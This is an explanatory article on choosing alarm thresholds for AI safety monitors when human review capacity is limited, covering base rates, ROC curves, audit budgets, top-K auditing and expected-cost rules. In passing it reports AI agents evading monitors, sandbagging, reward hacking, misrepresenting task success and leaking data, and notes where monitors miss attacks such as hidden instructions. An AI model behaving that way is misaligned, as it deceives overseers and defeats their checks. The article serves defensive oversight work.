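# Choosing alarm thresholds for AI safety monitors when human review is limited

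## What a monitor's threshold controls

An AI safety monitor reads another AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it works) and gives each case a suspicion score. The monitor flags every case that scores above a threshold, and a human reviewer then checks each flagged case individually, a check called an audit. Organisations use monitors because AI agents, which work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, produce far more text than people can read. The threshold determines which small part of that text a person sees.

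The threshold determines how far down the list of suspicious cases reviewers read. Lowering it catches more harmful cases but wastes more audits on harmless ones. It does not change how well the monitor distinguishes between the two.

### From a case to a flag

Setting a threshold first requires defining the alarm unit, which is what counts as one case. It can be a single message, a whole task, or a trajectory (the full record of one agent run). The example below uses trajectories.

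Monitors produce scores in several ways. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations while the model runs. Other monitors are language models instructed to rate what they read. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) had language models rate agents' messages for suspicion from 1 to 10, taking the mean of five ratings for most of the models. They counted a run as flagged if any message in it reached the threshold. Large deployments combine such monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response.

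Once the threshold is set, every case has one of four outcomes. A harmful case is a true positive if the monitor flags it and a false negative, or miss, if it doesn't. A benign case is a false positive, or false alarm, if the monitor flags it and a true negative if it doesn't. On an ordinary day, almost all cases are true negatives.

Four proportions describe the result:

- Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. Statisticians also call it the true-positive rate or power.
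- The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that the monitor flags, which statisticians call the type I error.
- Prevalence is the share of all cases that are harmful.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful.

Recall is calculated only from harmful cases and the false-positive rate only from benign ones, so neither changes when harm of the same kind becomes rarer. Precision does change, because it depends on both groups. A threshold's operating point is the recall and false-positive rate it produces.

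### An example: 100,000 trajectories, 500 audits

Suppose an organisation's agents produce 100,000 trajectories a day, of which 10 are harmful. Prevalence is then 1 in 10,000. The reviewers can audit 500 trajectories a day, which is their audit budget.

Benign scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About two thirds of them lie between −1 and 1, and roughly 1 in 44 lies above 2. Harmful scores follow a bell curve of the same width with mean 2.5. The two curves overlap, and benign trajectories are so numerous that about 620 a day score higher than the average harmful one.

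| False-positive rate | Threshold | Recall | Flags per day | Harmful cases caught per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.28 | 103 | 2.8 | 2.7% |
| 0.5% | 2.58 | 0.47 | 505 | 4.7 | 0.93% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.57 | 1,006 | 5.7 | 0.57% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 0.80 | 5,008 | 8.0 | 0.16% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.89 | 10,008 | 8.9 | 0.09% |

In the 0.5% row, the monitor raises false alarms on 0.5% of the 99,990 benign trajectories, or about 500 a day. With a recall of 0.47, it also catches an average of 4.7 of the day's 10 harmful trajectories. The total of 505 flags is almost exactly what the reviewers can handle, and 4.7 divided by 505 gives a precision of 0.93%. So when the reviewers use their whole budget, fewer than 1 in 100 of the trajectories they open is harmful, and a little over half of the harmful ones never reach them. Moving to the 1% row would double their work and catch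 one more harmful trajectory a day.

This volume is about right for a large AI company. The trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand reported OpenAI's statement that it had monitored tens of millions of trajectories from its own coding agents over five months, or roughly 100,000 or more a day. About 1,000 conversations, around seven a day, set off moderate-severity alerts and went to human teams. Many of those came from staff deliberately provoking the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level.

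The example's monitor also performs within the range of current systems. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) ran several language models as auditors over agent transcripts that human reviewers at METR, which evaluates AI systems, had already labelled. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught about 80% of sandbagging (a model hiding what it can do), which happens to match the table, and nearly all reward hacking (a model cheating on the task it is scored on). Hall and Thompson concluded that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but do not look feasible where someone must catch nearly every instance.

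The prevalence is the least certain assumption, since it depends heavily on what counts as harmful. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, found severe monitor evasion in around 2% of them and severe misrepresentation of success in around 2%, possibly with some overlap. If 2% of the 100,000 trajectories were harmful, which is 200 times the example's figure, the threshold of 2.58 would produce about 1,430 flags a day, and two thirds of them would be correct. The example represents rare, deliberate sabotage, which is a different problem from agents lying about test results, even if the same monitor is used for both.

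### Why nearly every flag is a false alarm

The low precision in the table is no sign of a bad monitor. It follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, which here takes the form

precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate).

The same rule is easier to use with odds. Before the monitor scores a trajectory in the example, the odds that it is harmful are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by recall divided by the false-positive rate, which is 0.47 ÷ 0.005, or 94. This raises them to about 1 to 106. The flag is strong evidence, but harmful trajectories are so rare that a flagged one is still very probably benign.

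When the events a monitor looks for are rare, the share of its alarms that are right depends mostly on its false-positive rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates this with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that 1 person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. The paper then considers a computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusive record would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. If it caught only 70% of those records at the same false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms would be right.

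At 100 false alarms a day against two real intrusions, precision in Axelsson's installation is about 2%. Axelsson believed that at this level "no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off", but did not measure how security officers respond. This is more a reason to watch how reviewers behave than to reject every threshold with low precision. If a missed harmful trajectory does enough harm, 106 wasted audits for each catch can be worthwhile.

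Raising the threshold alone achieves high precision only by sacrificing most of the recall. For half of the flags in the example to be correct, the threshold would have to rise to about 4.67, where recall is 1.5% and the monitor catches roughly one of the 70 harmful trajectories each week. A better solution is a monitor that separates harmful from harmless trajectories more widely, but this has proved difficult in computer security. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity (2022)* found, more than twenty years after Axelsson's warning, that most detectors that do not rely on known attack signatures still had false-positive rates of around 1 in 100, with a rare exception at 1 in 1,000. In the example, a rate of 1 in 100 already produces twice as many flags as the reviewers can audit.

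Test collections can hide this effect because their builders need plenty of harmful cases to test on. The main set of split-up harmful requests that Pramod and colleagues used has 582 harmful runs and 583 benign ones. With its threshold still at 2.58, the example's monitor would have a precision of 99% on a set like that, but only 0.93% on real traffic. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues report recall at a false-positive rate of at most 10% instead of scores that depend on precision.

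Precision is an average over all flags, but flags with higher scores are more likely to be harmful. The likelihood ratio for a score is how many times more probable that score is for a harmful case than for a benign one. In the example, it equals e raised to the power (2.5 × score − 3.125). At a score of 1.25, halfway between the two means, the ratio is 1 and the score is not evidence either way. At 2.58 the ratio is about 28, so a trajectory that just reaches the threshold has about a 1 in 360 chance of being harmful, well below the 1 in 107 for flags as a whole. At a score of 4 the ratio is about 970 and the chance is about 1 in 11. At 4.93, harm is as likely as not. The 1 in 360 figure is the one to consider when deciding whether to lower a threshold, because the cases added would be even less likely to be harmful.

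The likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score here because the two bell curves have the same width. With real scores, it may not. For example, a monitor may give its highest scores to an unusual but harmless kind of trajectory, in which case the highest-scoring trajectories are not the most dangerous ones.

### The ROC curve and its area

Plotting recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The table's rows are five points on the example's curve. The curve starts at (0, 0), where the threshold is above every score and the monitor flags nothing, and ends at (1, 1), where the threshold is below every score and the monitor flags everything.

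The area under this curve, called AUROC, summarizes a monitor's performance in one number. It equals the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting as half. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, random scoring gives 0.5, and the monitor in the example has about 0.96. AUROC depends on both the monitor and the kind of harm. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, one monitor design had an AUROC of 0.96 on attacks that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, but 0.52 on attacks that hide an instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email.

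AUROC is convenient for comparing monitors because it needs no threshold, but it is nearly useless for running one. It averages over the whole curve, while the organisation in the example can handle only false-positive rates up to 0.5%. Two monitors with the same AUROC can perform very differently in that range. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that combine activations with the visible text. One had an AUROC of 0.957, almost the same as the example's monitor, but at a threshold fixed beforehand for a 5% false-positive rate it caught 64% of the target cases, compared with 80% for the example's monitor. On a different task, a monitor with a lower AUROC of 0.935 caught 72%.

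Gao's most extreme result came from agents facing hidden instructions, where a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of 38 unsafe cases at its 5% threshold. Part of the gap arises because Gao computed the AUROC over single attempts but set the threshold for groups of ten attempts at the same task. The 38 cases were also fewer than the 40 Gao had required in advance. Even so, no one could have predicted from the AUROC that the monitor would miss every unsafe case at this threshold.

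A recall figure is just as hard to interpret without its false-positive rate. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, refitted one detection pipeline to different review budgets. Recall was 0.26 at a budget of 1%, 0.44 at both 5% and 10%, and 0.69 at 20%, and any of these figures could be reported as the system's recall.

A monitor may be unable to reach some points on the curve. The example's threshold can produce any false-positive rate because a bell curve is smooth, but a monitor that rates cases from 1 to 10 has a limited number of distinct scores. If many benign cases share the top score, every threshold that flags anything flags all of them. This happened to the design with the AUROC of 0.52, and no usable threshold brought its false-positive rate on hidden instructions below 63%. No threshold makes such a monitor practical for a team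 that can audit only 1 case in 200.

### Four rules for choosing a point

Where the curve offers a choice, that choice depends on more than the scores. *Agentic Commerce Bench* compared a pattern-matching judge with a language-model judge and found that neither dominated the other, so it left the preference to depend on the costs the user assigns to misses and false alarms. Gao formulates the choice either as maximizing the detection rate within a limit on false alarms, or as maximizing the benefit of detection minus the costs of false alarms and of running the monitor. Four rules are in common use, and they do not all give the same threshold on the example.

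- The expected-cost rule takes as given the prevalence, the cost of a missed harmful case and the cost of a wasted audit, and picks the threshold with the lowest average total cost.
- The Neyman-Pearson rule, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, takes as given a ceiling on the false-positive rate and picks the threshold with the highest recall under that ceiling.
- Recall at a fixed false-positive rate takes as given a conventional rate, often 1% or 5%, and reads off the recall there, which makes it first of all a way to compare monitors.
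- The F1 rule takes as given a labelled dataset, along with whatever prevalence that dataset happens to have, and picks the threshold with the highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

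## Turning reviewer capacity into a limit on flags

Under any of these rules, reviewers need time to audit every flagged case. The example assumed a budget of 500 audits a day, but a real budget depends on the number of reviewers and how long each audit takes.

### From reviewer hours to a share of traffic

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors cause large losses, expresses the limit on review capacity as V × L ≤ C. V is the number of cases that need review in a period, L is the time a reviewer needs for one case at the required depth, and C is the total reviewer time available in that period. Reviewers can therefore handle at most C / L flags per period.

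Suppose the organisation in the example has 25 reviewers who each spend five hours a day on audits, for a total of 7,500 minutes. If an audit takes 15 minutes, they can do 500 a day, which is 0.5% of the 100,000 trajectories. A threshold of 2.58 flags that share.

C is the time people spend auditing, which is less than their contracted hours and shrinks when they are tired or overloaded. L includes the time reviewers take to read the flagged activity, judge whether it is concerning, and decide what to do about it, as in the process that GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes.

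The same 25 people could work faster or more thoroughly:

| Minutes per audit | Audits per day | Share of traffic | Threshold | Harmful trajectories audited per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,500 | 1.5% | 2.17 | 6.3 |
| 15 | 500 | 0.5% | 2.58 | 4.7 |
| 30 | 250 | 0.25% | 2.81 | 3.8 |
| 90 | 83 | 0.083% | 3.15 | 2.6 |

The last row is realistic for difficult material. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors spent 90 minutes on each research project, not counting time when experiments ran unattended, and had two AI-written audits to help them.

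Lengthening audits from 15 minutes to 90 reduces the number of harmful trajectories that reach a reviewer by only 45%, because reviewers drop the lowest-scoring flags first. Reviewers can also miss the harm in a trajectory they open. If, given the same trajectories, they would recognise less than about 55% as many harmful ones in 15 minutes as in 90, the longer audits catch more harm with the same staff.

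Monitoring teams are mostly under pressure to shorten audits. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. The promoted examiners searched less and granted more patents, which were on average less valid. A monitoring team that meets its budget by hurrying may likewise close harmful flags as harmless, and its daily audit count won't show these mistakes. It is safer to decide first how long a proper audit takes and then calculate the number of flags from that.

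When there are more flags than the reviewers can handle, an organisation has other options besides raising the threshold. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer per period for each level of risk. If the load exceeds that maximum, the organisation should slow the agents' work, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. These measures cost money or reduce output, but they avoid the loss of recall that comes with a higher threshold.

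### Choosing the alarm unit

The 0.5% budget is a share of trajectories, but many monitors score every step or message within a trajectory, and each score can produce a false alarm. If a monitor scores n steps of a benign trajectory, each with an independent false-positive rate of p, the probability of no flags is (1 − p)^n. The trajectory's false-positive rate is then 1 − (1 − p)^n. Gao calculates that a rate of 5% per step becomes 23% over 5 steps, 40% over 10 and 64% over 20.

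Real steps are seldom independent. An agent legitimately testing passwords may look suspicious at every step, so ten alarms may fall on one task instead of on ten different tasks. If we don't assume independence, we know only that the task's rate is between p and np (or 1, if np is larger). With 10 steps and a rate of 5% per step, the task's rate is between 5% and 50%.

Suppose each trajectory in the example has ten steps and someone mistakenly applies the 0.5% limit to steps. If the steps are independent, the monitor flags about 4.9% of benign trajectories, or 4,900 a day, nearly ten times what the reviewers can audit. A limit of 0.05% per step would keep the rate per trajectory at or below 0.5% however the alarms cluster, but if they cluster heavily within a few trajectories, most of the review capacity would go unused.

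Measuring the rate per trajectory directly is better, by taking the highest score in each trajectory and setting the threshold on those scores. Pramod and colleagues' rule for flagging a run, described earlier, is equivalent. The bell curves in the example describe one score per trajectory, so they can represent these highest scores.

Longer runs will still take up more of the reviewers' time. Pramod and colleagues walk through one run with 72 messages. If each benign message had a 0.05% chance of being flagged, and the messages were independent, a benign run of that length would have a 3.5% chance of a flag, seven times the chance for a run of ten messages. Auditing long runs more often is a poor use of audits unless those runs are also more likely to be harmful.

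The natural alarm unit is whatever a reviewer opens and closes as one audit. Gao likewise argues that an organisation bears the cost of false alarms per task or trajectory, however many rows the monitor's test data has. A single message is quick to read, but it may reveal little if an attacker has split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. A larger unit, such as all of an agent's attempts at the same task, spares reviewers from opening near-identical records separately, but each audit takes longer and the monitor has more chances to raise a false alarm. Changing the unit therefore means recalculating the minutes per audit, the number of cases and the share of traffic.

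### All flags or only false alarms

Reviewers have to audit every flag, whether it is correct or not, so their hours limit the total number of flags. A limit on the false-positive rate covers only flags on benign cases. The two are related by

share flagged = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate.

With 10 harmful trajectories in 100,000, the first term hardly matters. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.5% flags 0.505% of all traffic, which is five more audits a day than flagging exactly 0.5%. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues treat the two limits as interchangeable in deployment.

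AI control evaluations, which test safeguards against AI systems that may be working against their overseers, commonly fix the audited share at a small percentage. Pramod and colleagues report that an influential early case used 2%. On a test set, recall can depend heavily on whether that percentage limits all flags or only false positives. Suppose a set has 500 harmful runs and 500 benign ones. Limiting all flags to 2% of runs allows 20 flags, so even a perfect monitor can catch at most 20 of the 500 harmful runs, a recall of 4%. Limiting false positives to 2% of benign runs allows 10 false alarms and any number of correct flags. The example's monitor would have a recall of 4% under the first limit and 67% under the second.

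Recall can never exceed the share of trajectories flagged divided by the prevalence, and this ceiling can apply to real traffic too. At the higher prevalence of 2% considered earlier, the example would have 2,000 harmful trajectories a day, and reviewers with 500 audits could see at most a quarter of them. A false-positive limit of 0.5% would not keep the number of flags within 500. The threshold would have to rise to about 3.26, where nearly 90% of the flags are correct and recall is 22%.

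The two limits also need different data. An organisation can set a limit on all flags without knowing which cases are harmful, because the threshold is a quantile of the scores. To flag 0.5% of traffic, it takes the score that 99.5% of recent trajectories fall below. *Constrained Classification and Ranking via Quantiles* (2018) uses this fact to build such a limit into classifier training. A false-positive limit requires scores from cases known to be benign. Pramod and colleagues prefer the false-positive limit because the resulting rate does not depend on how common misuse is. When harm is very rare, nearly all traffic is benign, so both methods give almost the same threshold.

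*General Framework for Binary Classification on Top Samples* (Adam, Mácha and colleagues, 2020) shows that both problems come down to minimising misses below a threshold. The problems differ only in whether the threshold is a quantile of all the scores or of the benign ones. One use the paper mentions for the version that counts all flags is a system that sends the selected cases to expensive human evaluation.

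Clémençon and Vayatis (2019), in *Ranking the Best Instances*, call the requirement to flag a fixed share of cases a mass constraint. They prove that the best way to meet it is to flag the cases with the highest probability of being harmful. This choice gives the highest recall, the lowest false-positive rate and the fewest total errors. In the example, the 500 flags include about 495 false alarms, and the monitor misses about 5 harmful trajectories. Because the number of flags is fixed, a better monitor that replaced one false alarm with a harmful trajectory would have one fewer false alarm and one fewer miss.

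Only the order of the scores matters for this result. Doubling every score, or changing the scores in any other way that preserves their order, leaves the same cases at the top. An organisation can therefore fit a monitor's scores to a review budget even if they aren't accurate probabilities, but they do have to rank the cases well.

### A fixed threshold or the K highest scores

A threshold set from last month's traffic to flag 500 trajectories a day will flag more on some days and fewer on others. If trajectories are independent and the average is 500 flags, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 22. Almost half of all days exceed the budget, and about 1 in 40 exceeds 545. Reviewers cannot carry over unused capacity from quiet days, so a backlog builds up after busy ones.

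A small margin fixes this. Raising the threshold from 2.58 to 2.61 lowers the average to 457 flags a day, and only about 1 day in 40 goes over 500. The monitor then misses only about one more harmful trajectory every eight days.

Real counts vary more than this because agents' work comes in bursts and its volume changes. On a day with 150,000 trajectories, the original threshold would flag about 760. Counts also change when one model replaces another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each continued the same 54,218 internal coding tasks, and a monitor graded the results for misaligned behaviour on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Sol received 73 flags at severity 3 or above, and Astra received 34. Replacing Sol with Astra would roughly halve these flags without any change to the monitor or its cut-off.

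The alternative is to rank each day's trajectories by score and audit the top K, where K is the number of audits available. This never exceeds the budget. Search engine researchers evaluate such rankings by precision at K, the share of the top K results that are relevant. In the example, precision at 500 is 0.94%. Since K is fixed, the monitor with the highest precision at K also has the highest recall.

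In *Accuracy at the Top*, Boyd, Cortes and colleagues argue that a fixed K does not carry over to new data. If a system learns to get the top 500 right on one dataset, it is unclear what K should be on a dataset twice as large. They propose training for a fixed fraction of the cases, so that K grows with the dataset. This makes sense for training a scoring system, but reviewers' hours do not grow with the traffic. If the traffic doubles to 200,000 trajectories with 20 harmful ones, a fixed 0.5% would require 1,000 audits. If K stays at 500, the reviewers audit 0.25% and recall falls from 0.47 to 0.38.

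Their experiments also give a reason to compare monitors at the share of cases that reviewers can handle. On a small set of radar signals, their method and an older one both had a precision of 0.89 in the top 19%, but in the top 1%, precision was 0.85 for their method and 0.35 for the older one. The top 1% was only about one signal per test, so those last two figures are very noisy.

The main drawback of top-K auditing is delay. Nobody knows which 500 scores are the day's highest until the day is over, and by then some harm can't be undone. Pramod and colleagues give the example of stolen data, which nobody can retrieve once an agent has sent it. Ranking every half hour shortens the wait but leaves only about 10 audits per batch. Reviewers may then skip a case in a busy half hour that has a higher score than one they audit in a quiet half hour.

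An organisation can avoid most of this loss by combining the two methods. In the example, reviewers could audit every trajectory that scores above 3.09 as soon as it arrives, about 103 a day, and use the remaining 397 audits on the highest of the other scores at the end of the day. They would audit the same 500 trajectories that a daily ranking would select, but an average of 2.8 of the 4.7 harmful ones would no longer wait for the ranking.

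The two methods also behave differently when harm suddenly becomes common. If a compromised tool makes 1,000 of the day's trajectories harmful, the fixed threshold of 2.58 produces about 960 flags, and the team can tell from that count alone that something has changed. With top-K auditing, reviewers still open 500 cases, though they would find harm in about two thirds of them. A team that audits the top K should therefore also count how many scores exceed a fixed level each day.

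### Flag volumes at OpenAI and Anthropic

Published figures from AI companies are much lower than the example's 0.5%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) puts the share of trajectories from OpenAI's internal coding agents that went to human review at 0.001% to 0.01%. At 100,000 trajectories a day, that would be 1 to 10 flags a day.

According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI's monitor reviews each interaction within 30 minutes after it ends, assigns it a category and a severity, and alerts the teams that investigate. OpenAI said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, as well as others that nobody had reported. This is encouraging but is weak evidence about recall, since employees can report only the misbehaviour they notice. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure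 how much misbehaviour the monitor misses, as a share of the total, on real traffic.

If the example's monitor were limited to 10 flags a day, its threshold would be about 3.75 and it would catch one harmful trajectory a day. At one flag a day, it would catch one every three days. OpenAI's monitor may separate harmful from benign cases far better than the example's monitor does. Its low number of flags also depends on which severities it sends to people.

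In the GPT-6 Astra simulation, 0.063% of tasks were flagged at severity 3 or above and 13.62% at severity 1 or 2. At those rates, a cut-off at severity 3 would produce 63 flags from 100,000 trajectories a day, which is an eighth of the example's audit budget. A cut-off at severity 1 would produce about 13,700 flags, roughly 27 times the budget. If the organisation chose severity 3, it would need a finer score to rank the milder cases and use the remaining audits well. It would also have to account for the difference between severity, which is how bad the behaviour is, and suspicion, which is how likely it is to be real.

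*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports a different arrangement at Anthropic, where monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of those. If staff picked the 50 at random, a flagged harmful transcript would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. Companies often have AI agents review the flags first, which can improve those odds considerably.

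Adding such a first pass means setting two thresholds. The monitor's threshold decides which cases go to automated review, and the compute available for that review limits it. Reviewers' hours limit only the second threshold, which decides which cases people see. A harmful case has to pass both. If the monitor flags 90% of harmful cases and the automated review passes on half of those, people see 45% of harmful cases. Lowering the first threshold can raise that to at most 50% unless the automated review passes on a larger share.

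## Setting the threshold by expected cost

The expected-cost rule determines how many cases are worth auditing by comparing the cost of an audit with the harm it is likely to prevent. Reviewers' hours limit how many cases a team can audit.

### When a case is worth an audit

Suppose an audit costs C, and catching a harmful case is worth B, the loss that the reviewer prevents. If a case has probability p of being harmful, auditing it prevents an average loss of p × B. The audit pays for itself if this is at least C, so the monitor should flag every case with

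p ≥ C ÷ B.

Setting the threshold by expected cost can mean flagging cases that are almost certainly benign. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that refusing a large credit card payment can be rational even if the payment is most likely legitimate.

Elkan's version of the rule allows a different cost for each of the four outcomes. The probability at which flagging becomes worthwhile is

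p* = (false alarm − true negative) ÷ [(false alarm − true negative) + (miss − true positive)],

where each name stands for the cost of that outcome. The first difference is the extra cost of getting a benign case wrong, and the second is the extra cost of getting a harmful case wrong. Both have to be positive, or the best policy would be to flag everything or nothing. Only their ratio affects the threshold. A team therefore doesn't need to agree on what a miss costs in dollars, as long as it agrees on how many wasted audits a miss is worth.

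A common simplification assigns zero cost to both correct outcomes. If an audit costs C and a miss costs L, the threshold is then C ÷ (C + L). But review teams also audit correct flags, so a true positive costs C too. The two Cs in the denominator then cancel, and the threshold becomes C ÷ L. This matches the section's first formula if catching a case prevents the whole loss. When a miss costs as much as 1,000 audits, the two thresholds are 0.000999 and 0.001, a negligible difference. When a miss costs only twice as much as an audit, they are one third and one half.

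Elkan shows how easy it is to assign these costs inconsistently. A dataset of German loan applications comes with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. But refusing an applicant leaves the bank with the same cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal must have the same cost. The dataset's costs include the profit the bank forgoes by refusing good customers but not the profit it earns by accepting them. Elkan recommends measuring all gains and losses from one fixed baseline, such as the bank's position before the decision.

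### From probabilities to scores

Few monitors output the probability of harm in real traffic. In terms of the likelihood ratio, which multiplies the odds of harm, the monitor should flag a case if

likelihood ratio ≥ [(1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence] × [C ÷ (B − C)].

When harm is rare and the value of a catch (B) far exceeds the cost of an audit (C), the right-hand side is very nearly C ÷ (prevalence × B). The denominator is the expected loss from a random trajectory. If an audit costs ten times that loss, it is worthwhile only when the odds of harm given the score are at least ten times the base odds.

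Even a monitor that does output probabilities may have learned them from data with a far higher share of harmful cases than real traffic. Elkan derives a correction for this, which assumes that harmful cases look the same in the training data as in real traffic, and that benign cases do too. Suppose a monitor trained on equal numbers of harmful and benign trajectories gives a trajectory a 90% probability of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. If 1 in 10,000 real trajectories is harmful, the corrected odds are 9 to 9,999, a probability of 0.09%. A team that audits only trajectories above 0.1% would not audit this one.

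On the ROC curve, the same rule becomes a condition on slope. All operating points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line whose slope is the right-hand side of the inequality above. The curve's slope at any threshold is the likelihood ratio of the score at that threshold. The curve is steep at the left, so each extra false alarm there brings a large gain in recall. Expected cost is lowest where the curve has flattened to the slope of the line, because beyond that point the extra false alarms add more expected cost than the extra recall removes.

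### The example in dollars

Suppose an audit in the example costs $100 and catching a harmful trajectory is worth $100,000. The rule then flags trajectories with at least a 0.001 probability of being harmful. This threshold corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 10 and a score of 2.17. At that score, the monitor flags about 1,500 trajectories a day with a recall of 0.63.

The reviewers can audit only 500 cases a day, so the threshold has to stay at about 2.58. The table gives the value of auditing the day's last and least suspicious case at different staffing levels.

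| Audits per day | Chance that the last case is harmful | Value of the last audit | Net of its $100 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.49% | $490 | $390 |
| 500 | 0.27% | $274 | $174 |
| 1,000 | 0.15% | $147 | $47 |
| 1,500 | 0.10% | $100 | $0 |
| 5,000 | 0.03% | $27 | −$73 |

At 500 audits a day, one more audit would prevent an average loss of about $274 and cost $100. The difference of $174 is the shadow price of an audit, the net gain from one more when the budget is exhausted. Economists calculate it as the Lagrange multiplier on the budget limit. *Health care input constraints and cost effectiveness analysis decision rules* uses the same method for limited health budgets. When the audit budget is binding, the best threshold satisfies p × B = C + shadow price, where p is the probability of harm at the threshold, which amounts to treating each audit as if it cost $274.

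A positive shadow price is a reason to hire. One more reviewer does 20 audits a day, for a net gain of about $3,400 a day, provided that the $100 covers the full cost of a new reviewer. The gain shrinks with each hire, because each works further down the list. Going from 25 reviewers to 50 would add about $49,000 a day, while going from 50 to 75 would add only about $10,000. Hiring beyond 75 would lose money. Multiplying the shadow price by the 1,000 extra audits gained by going from 25 reviewers to 75 would give $174,000 a day, nearly three times the true gain.

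If new reviewers cost more than existing ones, the organisation should stop hiring sooner. At $150 per extra audit, it should stop at just under 1,000 audits a day. With a sensible threshold, the first 500 audits are worth a net $419,000 a day, about 88% of what 1,500 would be worth.

The shadow price also matters when audits differ in length. *Estimating the opportunity costs of bed‐days* values a patient's time in a hospital bed by the net benefit the next patient would have gained from it. By the same reasoning, a 90-minute audit displaces six 15-minute audits that would have prevented about $1,640 of losses. The longer audit is therefore worthwhile only for trajectories with at least a 1.6% chance of being harmful, unless it catches harm that a short one would miss.

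### What counts as a cost

The $100,000 is the loss that a catch prevents, which can be much less than the damage a harmful trajectory does. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful trajectories they review, or half of the damage has already happened by the time they look, flagging a harmful trajectory is worth $50,000 on average. The probability threshold then doubles to 0.002 and the number of flags worth auditing falls from 1,500 to about 720, so worse reviewers justify fewer audits even though they miss more harm.

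The cost of a false alarm depends on what a flag triggers. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe for spotting calls in which an agent leaks information. If a flag sends one call to review, the share of calls flagged determines the reviewers' workload. If a flag halts the agent, one false alarm can ruin a whole episode of work, so a stricter threshold makes sense. The paper's stricter threshold flagged only 0.1% of calls in episodes where the agent refused to leak, but caught just 26% of leaking episodes by their first leak.

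Harmful cases also differ in how much damage they can do. In Elkan's credit card example, the bank loses the full amount of any fraudulent payment it approves, so it should refuse a large payment at a lower probability of fraud than a small one. Similarly, an agent that can delete a production database may put $1 million at risk, while one confined to a test environment may put $1,000 at risk. If an audit costs $100, the first agent is worth checking when the probability of harm is at least 1 in 10,000, and the second when it is at least 1 in 10. When the budget allows only 500 audits, the team should choose the trajectories with the highest probability of harm multiplied by potential loss. Clémençon and Vayatis's result that a team should audit the most probable cases applies when all harms are equally bad.

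The rule assumes that every audit costs the same, which stops being true once reviewers tire. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews and 125 actions to judge, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of the actions let 42% through. The simulation has no data from real reviewers, and reviewing everything is worse than reviewing less in it directly because it assumes that people tire. Still, it illustrates how each unnecessary flag can make the next audit worse, which the $100 doesn't account for.

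Turan's work also shows that a cost ratio can be misleading on a test set with many dangerous cases. The 125 actions included 42 that were safe, 52 that needed approval and 31 that the monitor should have blocked. Allowing an action that should have been blocked cost 50 units, while escalating a safe action to the reviewer cost 1. Escalating all 125 actions would cost 73 units and allowing them all would cost 1,810, which explains why the lowest-cost threshold escalated almost everything. With the same 50 to 1 ratio, the rule would flag fewer than 40 of the 100,000 trajectories in the example, because harm there is so rare.

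### How Google DeepMind weighted errors for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe choosing a threshold for a widely used system. The Google DeepMind team built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the results informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini. The probe the team selected for further study calculates a weighted average score within each window of ten tokens (words or parts of words) and takes the highest average as the prompt's score, so the rest of a very long prompt doesn't dilute the score of a short harmful passage.

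For each probe, the team chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data. Misses had a weight of 5, and false alarms on hard benign cases, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, had a weight of 2. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, because the team wanted the probe to almost never classify these as malicious. The team deliberately made the test data different from the validation data. For example, the ordinary prompts were all about coding in the test set but unrelated to it in the validation set.

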